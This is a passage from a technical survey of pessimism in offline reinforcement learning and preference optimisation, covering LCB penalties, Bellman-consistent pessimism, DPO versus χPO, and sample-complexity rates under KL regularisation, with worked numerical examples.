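| Best reply tried 1,000 times, the others once | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best reply tried once, the others 1,000 times | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |

In the second log, the pessimistic learner chooses a bad reply that appears often, while the optimistic learner chooses a better one that appears rarely. A worst-case analysis over all possible rewards includes problems of both kinds, so it can't rank one rule above the other.

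Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule is nearly the best on every individual problem. Their proof uses two actions and a rule that picks action 1 unless action 2 has a clearly higher average. If the required lead is a modest multiple of 1/√(trials of the less-tried action), this rule still has the best worst-case rate, up to a constant. When action 1 is better, it makes far fewer mistakes than an unbiased rule. The reverse rule, which favours action 2, has the same advantage when action 2 is better, and no single rule can match both.

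This doesn't contradict Yin and Wang's lower bound. They compare each problem with its hardest neighbour, so a rule can't beat the bound just because its bias happens to favour the right action.

Pessimism does have an advantage under another criterion. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's shortfall by the difficulty of the problem, which they define as the error in estimating the best action's value when the best action is already known. With Gaussian reward noise, this ratio stays below a multiple of √(log n) for the LCB rule but can grow without limit for greedy and optimistic rules.

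In the first log, the best reply's approval rate has a standard error of about 0.015, and the greedy learner's shortfall of 0.30 is about twenty times as large. In the second log, the standard error is about 0.49, and the pessimistic learner's shortfall is smaller than that. Pessimism therefore fails only when the data give a poor estimate of the best action's value. This follows from the inequality with 2b(a), whose right-hand side is small when that value is easy to estimate.

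The positive results for LCB, like the result of Zhu and colleagues, do not cover problems where the best action is rare in the data. The upper limit that Rashidinejad and colleagues place on C\* excludes the second log, where C\* is about 100,000.

A developer has to decide which kind of log is more likely. Xiao and colleagues offer some support for the first kind. If a random subset of the actions is well explored and the rest have one trial each, their bound for the pessimistic rule is better than their bound for the optimistic rule in most cases. With ten actions, five of them well explored, this happens at least 99.6 per cent of the time, but with only two actions the guarantee drops to 50 per cent. Their simulations show the same trend in actual performance.

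Logs from a reasonably good assistant also tend to resemble the first kind, because the assistant often gives good replies. A log of deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies may resemble the second, and a pessimistic learner trained only on it could choose the bad reply with the most data.

Besides helping to choose between policies, pessimism guards against overestimating the chosen policy's value. In the first log, the greedy learner estimates 100 per cent approval for its policy, which actually gets 30 per cent. The LCB learner's lower bound is 54 per cent, and its policy gets 60 per cent. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) studies estimates of a policy's long-run average reward. It requires the probability that the estimate exceeds the true value to shrink exponentially, at a chosen rate, as the log grows. The least conservative estimate that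 meets this requirement is the policy's worst-case value over a set of environments close to the data. A developer who has to certify a policy before deployment may care more about limiting overestimation in this way than about the minimax rate.

### Penalties in large state spaces

An assistant rarely sees exactly the same request twice, so it can't keep a separate count for every state. It has to generalise. In the linear model that Jin and colleagues study, d known features φ(s, a) determine the expected reward and the transition probabilities. The learner fits the value of each decision by linear regression and subtracts

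Γ(s, a) = β · √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a))

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged decisions at that step, plus the identity matrix. The square root measures how little the log reveals about the direction φ(s, a). With a separate feature for every decision, it equals 1/√(count + 1), which brings back the LCB penalty.

The penalty is pointwise: the learner lowers the value of every decision separately. By the inequality above, the shortfall is at most twice the penalty along the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can have a shortfall smaller than a constant times the same sum of square roots without β. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of β, which is of order dH up to logarithms. With d = 100 and H = 10, that is a factor of 1,000 in the error and a million in the number of samples. The theorem doesn't determine whether the method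 is wasteful or the lower bound is too weak.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that at least part of it is unnecessary. Their method uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a decision equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For each policy, the learner collects all the value functions in its class that satisfy this equation closely enough on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest starting value among these functions, then picks the policy with the highest score.

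A small example shows why Bellman-consistent pessimism is less pessimistic than pointwise pessimism. Suppose a reply leads with equal probability to situation A or situation B. The data show that the two values add up to 1, but each could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Pointwise pessimism gives both situations a value of 0.3, so the reply also gets 0.3. Bellman-consistent pessimism gives the reply 0.5, because every value function that fits the data does. If another reply were known to have a value of 0.4, the pointwise learner would wrongly prefer it.

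In the linear case, with n logged decisions, the error bounds compare as follows, leaving out the horizon, logarithms and a similar measure of coverage:

- pointwise penalties: √(d²/n)
- Bellman-consistent pessimism: √(d/n)

The second method therefore needs fewer samples by a factor of d. This comparison holds only when the set of actions is finite and small. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its proof for greedy policies. Repairing it would have added a dependence on the number of actions, so the later version uses log-linear (softmax) policies instead.

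The saving shows that the extra factor of d isn't inherent, but the pointwise form is only partly responsible for it. Jin and colleagues can also keep pointwise penalties and reduce β from order dH to order √d·H by dividing the log into H parts and using a different part for each step. Without the split, the estimated value of the next state depends on the same data as the regression, so the proof has to cover every value function the learner might have produced. That set is large, partly because each function contains a penalty with its own d × d matrix. Splitting the data removes the dependence but leaves each step with only 1/H of the records. The net saving in samples is a factor of d/H, or 10 in the example with d = 100 and H = 10.

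### A practical algorithm with a slower rate

The Bellman-consistent method has to evaluate every policy separately, which is impractical, so Xie and colleagues propose an algorithm that runs for T rounds. In each round, it finds a value function that gives the current policy a low starting value while keeping the Bellman error small, then updates the policy to choose actions with high values under that function more often. The final policy is a random choice among the T policies.

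This algorithm's error bound shrinks as n^(-1/5) in general and as n^(-1/3) in the linear case, more slowly than the n^(-1/2) rate of the impractical method.

In the analysis, both exponents come from a tradeoff in λ, the weight of the penalty that the algorithm uses instead of a hard limit on the Bellman error. The shortfall includes a term of about λ^(-1/2), because a smaller λ allows a larger Bellman error, and a term of about λ/n, because a larger λ magnifies the noise in the data. The best balance is λ = n^(2/3), which makes the shortfall about n^(-1/3).

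In the general case, the optimisation error falls as T^(-1/2) with the number of rounds T, but the set of policies the algorithm might produce grows with T. The proof has to hold for all of these policies, which raises the statistical error to about (T/n)^(1/3). The two errors are equal at T = n^(2/5), where each is about n^(-1/5).

Xie and colleagues call their measure of the policy set conservative and prove no lower bound for practical algorithms. Yin and Wang cite an actor-critic method, which also alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, as near-optimal in a related linear setting. So, at least in the linear case, the slow exponents come from this algorithm and its proof, and are not known to be necessary for fast computation.

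### When coverage and a correct model are not enough

In large state spaces, C\* is often too strict a measure of coverage, because most future requests never appear in the log. Xie and colleagues instead compare the size of each possible Bellman error under the best policy with its size in the data, and take the largest ratio over the value functions in the class. This ratio is never larger than the corresponding ratio of frequencies, and it can be much smaller, because a request missing from the log does no harm if errors about it also show up on logged requests. But if the value functions have a separate feature for medical answers, the log still has to contain medical answers.

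This kind of coverage has to be combined with assumptions about the class of value functions. The natural one is realisability, which means that the class contains the true value function of every policy under consideration. Xie and colleagues also assume completeness, which means that if the learner takes any function in the class and computes the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, the result is also in the class.

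Completeness matters because the learner has to test wrong candidates as well as the right one. It tests a candidate by comparing the candidate's values with targets, which are the observed rewards plus the candidate's own values for the next states. These targets are noisy, so even the true value function has a positive squared error. The learner estimates the noise by finding the function in the class that fits the targets best. If no function in the class fits them well, the learner can't separate the noise from the rest of the candidate's error, and it may keep a wrong candidate or reject the right one.

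Realisability alone is not enough in general. Xie and colleagues cite proofs of this in various settings by Zanette and by Weisz and colleagues, and Yin and Wang cite lower bounds that are exponential even with linear function approximation. These results apply to every method, not just pessimistic ones, so a polynomial guarantee for a large state space depends on assumptions that the developer may be unable to check. The linear model of Jin and colleagues satisfies completeness automatically, but only because it assumes that the features describe the transitions as well as the rewards.

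The difficulty disappears when each episode ends after one reply. With no next state, the targets are just the observed rewards, and completeness requires only that the class contain the true reward function. A developer who learns from ratings of single replies therefore needs a correctly specified reward model and adequate coverage, but those two conditions may not be enough for whole conversations.

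## Pessimism when the data are comparisons

A rating is a noisy measurement of one reply's reward, whereas a comparison shows only which of two replies a labeller prefers. It doesn't measure how good either reply is on its own, and it gives little information about the gap between them when one is almost certain to win. Because of this second problem, guarantees for learning from comparisons often contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Ordinary learners face the same factor, so pessimism doesn't cause it. In other respects, pessimism lowers the amount of preference data a learner needs.

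### Only differences are visible

Suppose labellers compare direct answers with each other, and clarifying questions with each other, but never a direct answer with a clarifying question. Such data can't show which kind people prefer, however often each reply appears. Coverage therefore has to measure differences between replies, not counts of each reply.

In the linear model of Zhu and colleagues, a comparison depends on x, the features of one answer minus the features of the other, so any feature the answers share cancels. If their features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them helps estimate only the second feature's weight. A learner that penalised each answer for all the uncertainty in its value would give both an unlimited penalty, although the first feature does not affect the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference vector v from every answer's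 features. With v = (1, 0), only the second feature remains. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

### Why near-certain preferences are uninformative

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if labellers prefer one answer with probability p, the reward gap is Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the logistic function at that gap is

σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) = p(1 − p)

A small error in p therefore becomes an error in Δ that is 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. With n comparisons, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). The number of comparisons needed for a given precision is proportional to

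1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)

| Reward gap Δ | Preference for the better answer | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 950 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5,700 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 41,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

A learner can choose between two answers without knowing a large gap in their rewards precisely, but it needs precise estimates to rank two good answers that labellers have compared only with a bad one. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards 6, 5 and 0. A beats C 99.75 per cent of the time, and B beats C 99.33 per cent of the time. Estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 4,400 comparisons with C, split equally between A and B. If labellers compare A with B directly, A wins 73 per cent of the time and about 20 comparisons are enough.

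Comparing whole conversations can make this worse, because rewards add up over the steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a bound whose constants depend on the smallest slope of the logistic function over the full range of total reward. If ten steps can each earn up to 1, the totals for two conversations can differ by as much as 10, as in the last row of the table.

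### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues begin with the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ and build a confidence set around it:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f², with f of order √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

Here Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, B limits the length of θ, and λ is a small constant that keeps the set bounded. The curvature factor γ is the smallest logistic slope over all the reward gaps the model allows. The bound for robust DPO contains the same kind of factor. If features have length at most L, gaps can reach 2LB. The formula for γ contains 2LB in the proof but LB in the lemma. For LB = 3, 1/γ is 405 by the proof's formula and 22 by the lemma's.

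The confidence set is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that many comparisons explore and long in the others. Finding the worst reward inside it is easy because a policy's value is linear in θ. If φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, the worst-case value is

θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − f · √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄ − v))

The learner picks the policy with the highest penalized value estimate. By the same steps as in the LCB inequality, that policy's shortfall is at most twice the penalty of the best policy. The penalty depends on average features, so uncertainty can cancel across requests. For example, an unknown parameter that helps on half the requests and hurts equally on the other half adds nothing to the penalty.

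The four-action problem in which the greedy policy fails looks like this:

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Only one comparison gives information about the first feature. The labeller prefers a₂ in that comparison with probability 27 per cent, and the maximum likelihood estimate then makes the first feature look good. The greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1, but the mistake adds only about 1/√n to the weighted parameter error.

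The pessimistic learner's penalties on a₁ and a₂ don't shrink as n grows, because the extra comparisons all concern the second feature. The penalty on a₄ shrinks as n^(-1/2), because the many comparisons between a₁ and a₂ measure exactly the feature that distinguishes a₄ from a₃. The data therefore cover the best answer well, even though it never appears in them.

The lower bound that matches this guarantee in d and n does not contain γ. Its construction uses rewards so close together that every comparison is nearly a tie, so the bound can't show how the amount of data needed depends on the reward range.

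Some labellers rank K answers instead of comparing two. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the full likelihood of the ranking implies a sample size that grows as K⁴, a factor of 256 when K = 4. Splitting each ranking into pairs gives a bound without that factor. But Zhu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the full likelihood has smaller variance than splitting into pairs, and they attribute the K⁴ to a loose analysis.

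### χ² preference optimisation

Neural networks have no fixed feature vector from which to compute the ellipsoid. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a pessimistic method by changing one line of DPO. Let z = π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). In DPO, the policy's implied reward is β log z. Their method, χPO, uses

β(z + log z)

and then maximises the same likelihood, with the implied reward gaps clipped to a fixed range.

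The extra z comes from adding a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty. Up to constants, the χ² penalty is β times

C^π = the average of π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) when π chooses the answers

which is also a measure of how well the reference policy's data cover π. It averages the ratio, whereas the single-policy coefficient C\* takes the maximum.

With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as before. With the χ² term, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are roughly 500 million with KL and 21 with χ².

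To see why this amounts to pessimism, suppose the fitted reward gaps have a root-mean-square error of s on answers from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on answers from another policy π is at most about s√(C^π). This is never more than βC^π + s²/(4β), so the penalty absorbs all but s²/(4β) of any overestimate. For any comparison policy with coverage C, the shortfall is then at most of order

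s√C + βC + s²/β

The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third the cost of too little. Setting β to about s/√C balances them. If Π is a finite class of policies that contains the best regularised one, s is of order √(log|Π|/n) for a fixed reward range, so the shortfall is of order

√(C · log|Π| / n)

The bound depends only on the comparison policy's coverage. However, the developer has to know C to choose this β. Otherwise, a β proportional to n^(-1/2) gives a bound with C in place of √C, so reaching the same guarantee takes C times as many comparisons.

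### Where DPO needs more coverage

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers to one request. Each of the n comparisons is between two answers drawn independently from the reference policy.

| Answer | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | almost 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

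With probability about 13 per cent, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. It can't be expected to find a₁, but it should at least do as well as a₀, which has a coverage coefficient of 2.

For n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, DPO with the wrong reward function gives the worthless a₂ a probability of 69 per cent and falls short of a₀ by 0.34. With the same β, χPO gives a₂ about 0.05 per cent and falls short by 0.0004. DPO also lowers the probability of a₀ from 50 to 31 per cent, even though a₀ did well in the data. Huang and colleagues connect this with reports that DPO training often reduces the probability of both chosen and rejected answers.

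A bound for DPO never falls below a constant, because it has to allow for the policy that always picks a₂, whose coverage coefficient is 2n. DPO could still do well in this example with a careful choice of β, since the paper's formula gives a shortfall of only about 0.01 when β = 1/log n (about 0.11). The paper also reports a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every β. According to the paper, adding a supervised term that rewards imitation of the reference answers doesn't solve the problem either.

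In this setting, pessimism reduces the amount of data needed, and the experiments suggest that it also makes tuning easier. Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and had GPT-4o judge the results against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
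| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. The advantage appears when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker.

The single-policy guarantee depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Without it, preferences can be cyclic, and a natural goal is a policy that does well against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which the data cover the best policy well, with a coefficient of at most 2. Every method still has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however large n is. In this setting, a policy's quality depends on how it does against opponents that may be missing from the data.

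χPO also assumes that labels follow the model exactly. Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *SquareχPO*, replace its logarithmic loss with the squared error of the predicted probability, which limits the damage a wrong label can do. If an arbitrary process corrupts a fraction α of the labels, the bound gains a term proportional to √α that more data can't remove. If labels instead flip at random with a known probability, the shortfall still falls as n^(-1/2). They note that an earlier version of DPO for such labels had a rate of only n^(-1/4), even with linear rewards, so that slow rate was not inherent in the noise.

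### Reweighting a model that already exists

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, keep DPO's link function and put the pessimism into a set of possible rewards. For each request, the set allows the reward of answer a to lie anywhere within κ(a) of its estimate. The worst case lowers every estimate by κ(a), and the best policy under a KL penalty is then

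π(a) proportional to π_DPO(a) · exp(−κ(a)/β)

A developer can therefore make an existing DPO model pessimistic without retraining it. With β = 0.1, if one answer's κ is 0.3 larger than another's, the change divides its probability relative to the other answer by about 20.

κ depends on a graph of the data in which answers are points and comparisons are links. Answers with few links to the rest get a large κ. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the set contains the true rewards with high probability if the comparisons for each request connect all its answers. Few requests to a language model meet that condition. Their language-model test replaced κ with a heuristic ambiguity score, and accuracy stayed at 58 per cent. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from a small gridworld, where the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut constraint violations by 73 per cent.

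### Reward models and direct methods

A developer can apply pessimism to a separate reward model or directly to a policy. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a version of their method that uses a separate reward model, and this version doesn't need a limit on the rewards implied by the policies.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares the two approaches without pessimism, for linear rewards and log-linear policies. Its bound for the reward-model method depends on the number of reward parameters, and its bound for DPO on the number of policy parameters. With a well-chosen β, both bounds shrink at the same rate in n, so the approach with fewer parameters has the advantage.

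For single replies, the two numbers can be equal, because each reward function determines one best regularised policy. They can differ widely when decisions affect later steps. For example, "reach the exit" is a simple reward, but the policy that achieves it depends on the whole layout of the building. This is why the paper extends its comparison to problems with several steps.

The ranking can reverse when no linear function matches the true reward. The bound for the reward-model method then contains an error that more data can't remove, whereas adjusting β can shrink the corresponding term for DPO. This result assumes that the best regularised policy still belongs to the policy class, so it favours DPO only when the developer has a better model of good behaviour than of the reward behind it.

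### How much of the exponential factor is inherent

Let R be the largest possible reward gap. The table shows the factor by which R multiplies the number of comparisons in three results.

| Result | Order of the factor | R = 2 | R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood in large samples | e^R | 9.5 | 405 |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood, Zhu and colleagues | e^(2R) | 91 | 160,000 |
| χPO, Huang and colleagues | R²e^(4R) | 12,000 | 950 billion |

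Much of the growth from row to row comes from the proofs. Zhu and colleagues combine the smallest possible curvature with the largest possible label noise, but both equal p(1 − p), so a comparison with little curvature also has little noise. Using this fact removes one power of e^R in large samples. In χPO, clipping allows fitted gaps of up to 2R, twice the largest true gap. The logistic slope at a gap of 2R is about e^(−2R). Its inverse, e^(2R), matches the factor in the error bound, and squaring that factor gives e^(4R).

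Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and point out that earlier bounds contain it too. Upper bounds can't establish that, but a short calculation shows that part of the factor is unavoidable for passive data. Suppose the reference policy produces a bad answer almost every time and two good answers with probability 1/C each. The good answers are better than the bad one by about R and differ from each other by ε, but the learner doesn't know which is better. Out of n comparisons:

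- About 4n/C set a good answer against the bad one, and each gives information of order e^(−R)ε² about which good answer is better.
- About 2n/C² set the good answers against each other, and each gives information of order ε².

By Le Cam's argument, every method therefore needs at least on the order of

(C/ε²) · min(C, e^R)

comparisons to avoid a likely shortfall of order ε. When good answers are rare enough that C exceeds e^R, one full power of e^R is inherent. When they are common, they meet each other often and the extra factor in this example is at most about C. Whether passive learning ever requires the higher powers is a separate question that this calculation leaves open.

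### Choosing which answers to compare

If the developer can choose the comparisons, most of the exponential factor disappears. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, proved this after earlier work had conjectured that the factor might be unavoidable. Their method repeats two steps about R times:

1. Compare the current policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and train the policy to win as often as possible.
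2. Make the resulting policy the new opponent.

A policy that beats a weak opponent almost every time may still be far from the best, but its reward must exceed the opponent's by at least a constant. After about R rounds, the opponent is close enough to the best policy for comparisons with it to be informative.

The number of comparisons is of order dR⁷/ε², up to logarithmic terms and the size of the reward class. At R = 6, R⁷ is about 280,000 while e^R is about 400, and R⁷ remains larger until R reaches about 22. The theorem removes the exponential growth, but the number of comparisons can still be large. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features.

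In an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues compared training against opponents drawn from the current policy with training against opponents drawn from the initial one. After two rounds, both versions beat the initial model about 87 per cent of the time, but the average reward was −3.35 with current-policy opponents and −4.09 with initial-policy opponents. We would expect this pattern from saturation, since the win rate against a weak opponent barely rises as a model improves further. The third round is harder to interpret, because the rewards in the paper's table are inconsistent with its description of them.

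Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, compare the answer with the highest estimated reward to a newly chosen opponent in each round. The opponent also has a high estimated reward, but plausible reward functions disagree about the gap between the two. The main term of the total shortfall over T rounds grows only polynomially with the reward range. The number of rounds with large reward errors still has a factor exponential in that range, but it grows only logarithmically with T. Earlier work had a similar result for linear rewards.

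Both methods are optimistic, in that they favour answers that might be good, because the next labels will expose mistakes. A developer who uses them has to let the model produce answers of uncertain quality during data collection, but can apply pessimism afterwards, when choosing the policy to deploy.

Choosing which comparisons to label has limits, because if every available comparison is lopsided, there is no informative one to choose. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies a learner that picks from a fixed pool and must find the likely winner of every comparison in it. The learner's main label requirement is within a factor of 1/(8σ′(B)) of a lower bound, where B is the largest gap in the pool. This factor grows exponentially with B and is 51 at B = 6.

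A learner also cannot compare good answers that it never generates. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites proofs that any learner, whether or not it collects new data, may need about as many samples as the best policy's coverage coefficient. In the hard case, the starting policy is unlikely to produce the best answer even once in fewer samples than that.

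## Staying close to a reference policy: faster rates under KL regularisation

Preference training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. When error is measured on the penalised objective, a learner can reach an error of ε with about 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². Part of that saving comes from the fact that the error no longer measures lost reward alone. Pessimism still helps, because a learner without it can need exponentially more samples as the penalty gets weaker.

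The regularised objective is

J(π) = (average reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

and, as in the derivation of DPO, its best policy π\* is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Many papers write η for 1/β. All bounds below use β, so a small β means a weak penalty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and the shortfall is J(π\*) − J(π).

### Why the shortfall is quadratic

Suppose an assistant chooses between two replies that the reference policy gives equally often. Let Δ be the true difference in reward, and p the probability of giving the first reply. Up to a constant,

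J(p) = pΔ − β · [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives p\* = σ(Δ/β). Substituting Δ = β log(p\*/(1 − p\*)) back into J then gives

J(p\*) − J(p) = β · KL(p‖p\*)

A greedy learner that estimates the difference as Δ + e chooses p = σ((Δ + e)/β). The KL divergence between two biased coins is at most one eighth of the squared difference in their log-odds, which here differ by e/β. Therefore

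shortfall ≤ β · (e/β)²/8 = e²/(8β)

With n ratings of each reply, e is of order n^(-1/2), so the shortfall is of order 1/(βn). About 1/(βε) ratings of each reply are enough for a shortfall of ε.

The objective is flat at its maximum, so a small error in p lowers it very little. Without the penalty, the learner commits fully to one reply and loses all of |Δ| if it picks the wrong one, which leads to the ordinary n^(-1/2) rate.

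The shortfall is also never more than |e|. When β is very small, this limit is tighter than the quadratic bound unless |e| is below 8β.

### A different target

A policy with no shortfall on J can still give up reward, and more data can't recover this loss. If Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the best regularised policy gives the better reply 88 per cent of the time and loses 0.024 in average reward. With β = 1, it gives that reply only 55 per cent of the time and loses 0.09.

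A developer who cares only about reward has to lower β as the target error shrinks. Because π\* maximises J, its average reward falls short of any other policy π's by at most β · KL(π‖π_ref). If π makes no reply more than C times as likely as the reference does, this shortfall is at most β log C. Keeping the shortfall below ε requires β to be about ε/log C, and 1/(βε) then becomes log C/ε². The saving disappears, as expected, because no method can guarantee a better rate than 1/ε² for reward alone.

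The faster rate is a real benefit for a developer who values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, perhaps because the reference writes well and the reward measures only helpfulness. But a strong enough KL penalty makes the problem trivial. For single replies, the reference policy falls short of the regularised optimum by at most 1/(8β), so with β = 12.5 it is within 0.01 of that optimum without any data.

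### What pessimism adds

Both replies in the example are common. When some replies are rare, the learner's errors on them can be large, and it matters how often the learned policy gives those replies. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, start from the bound

shortfall ≤ (1/β) · (average of (r̂ − r)² under π_mid)

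where π_mid is the best regularised policy for some blend of the estimated reward r̂ and the true reward r. If r̂ overrates a rare reply, π_mid may give that reply often. Earlier work therefore assumed uniform coverage of all policies.

Pessimism removes this assumption. If r̂ is below r everywhere, moving the blend from r towards r̂ shifts probability away from the replies with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under π\*, so π\* can replace π_mid in the bound, and the data need to cover only the best regularised policy.

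Greedy learning can also reach the 1/ε rate, for a different reason. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy gives each reply between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does, so data from the reference policy cover all the candidates to some extent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use this to prove a 1/ε rate for comparisons without pessimism. Under Bradley-Terry, the amount of data they require contains a factor of e^(2/β), which is about 7 when β = 1 and nearly 500 million when β = 0.1. For general preferences, which may be cyclic, the factor grows as e^(8/β). Greedy and optimistic methods performed similarly in their simulations of learning with fresh data, but β was 1, so this is little evidence about how they compare under weak penalties.

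A calculation that is not in the paper shows that some exponential growth is inherent in greedy learning. Suppose users approve of a familiar reply half the time and of a rare reply a quarter of the time, and the reference policy gives the rare reply with probability 1/n. In a log of n ratings, the rare reply has about a 9 per cent chance of appearing exactly once and receiving approval. The greedy learner then estimates the rare reply's reward as 1 and makes that reply about e^(1/(2β))/n times as likely as the familiar one.

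With β = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the greedy learner gives the worse reply about 69 per cent of the time and has a shortfall of about 0.46. A similar problem exists for every n up to about e^(1/(2β)), which is 22,000 for β = 0.05 and 72 billion for β = 0.02. An LCB learner keeps the familiar reply and has almost no shortfall.

### The optimal rate for single decisions

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle how much data this problem needs, up to logarithmic factors. Their learner subtracts an LCB penalty from each reply's average rating and then forms the policy π_ref · exp(r̂/β). With S contexts, A actions and ratings of the reference policy's own replies, the number of ratings it needs matches a lower bound for every method:

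SAC / (ε · max(ε, β))

Here C is the single-policy coverage coefficient of the best regularised policy. The table uses SAC = 100 and sets constants to 1.

| Target shortfall ε | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The KL penalty reduces the amount of data needed only when ε is below β. In that range, a tenfold improvement in accuracy takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

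The regularised bound depends on AC and the unregularised bound for a single choice depends on C alone, but the two can be similar in size because C describes a different policy in each. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often among A replies, of which a third are equally good and the rest are slightly worse. An unregularised learner can aim for one good reply, which has a C of A. The regularised optimum spreads its probability over all the good replies, so its C is at most 3 and AC is at most 3A.

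Some of the earlier requirement came from the method. When applied to separate contexts and actions, the bound of Zhao and colleagues contains S²A², whereas the new one contains SA. Their penalty is larger than necessary for a table of separate averages because it has to allow for errors across a whole class of reward functions.

The faster rate also survives when the data are comparisons. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study labellers who protect their privacy by flipping each label with a known probability f. Leaving out coverage and the size of the reward class, their pessimistic learner's shortfall is of order

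e^B / (β(1 − 2f)²n)

where B is the range of rewards. If labellers flip a quarter of their labels, the developer needs four times as many. A lower bound matches the dependence on n and on privacy. The factor e^B reflects how little near-certain preferences reveal about reward gaps.

### Other penalties

χ² preference optimisation adds a χ² penalty to the KL term. Zhao and colleagues prove that with a χ² penalty, a greedy learner needs about 1/(βε) ratings, times a measure of the size of the reward class, however poorly the data cover the best policy. A lower bound matches this. In their simulations, coverage affected the shortfall under a KL penalty but had almost no effect under a χ² penalty.

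This works because the penalty is strong enough that the error on replies drawn from the reference policy bounds the shortfall. If the best reply is very rare under the reference, the regularised optimum hardly uses it, so a learner with no data on that reply falls only slightly short of the optimum. The developer still loses most of the benefit of that reply, but because of the objective rather than the missing data.

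Another option is forward KL, which reverses the divergence to KL(π_ref‖π). It mainly penalises a policy for dropping replies that the reference gives. Suppose one of two equally common replies has reward 1, the other has reward 0, and β = 0.1. The best policy gives the bad reply 0.005 per cent of the time under the usual penalty and 4.8 per cent of the time under forward KL.

Until recently, the best upper bound for forward KL was of order 1/ε². Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, use pessimism to lower it to

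C²SA / (βε)

and prove a lower bound of SA/(βε). The old exponent was therefore an artifact of earlier methods or proofs. The factor C² may be one too, since the lower bound doesn't contain it. As with the usual penalty, the 1/ε² rate returns when β is small.

### When errors build up over several steps

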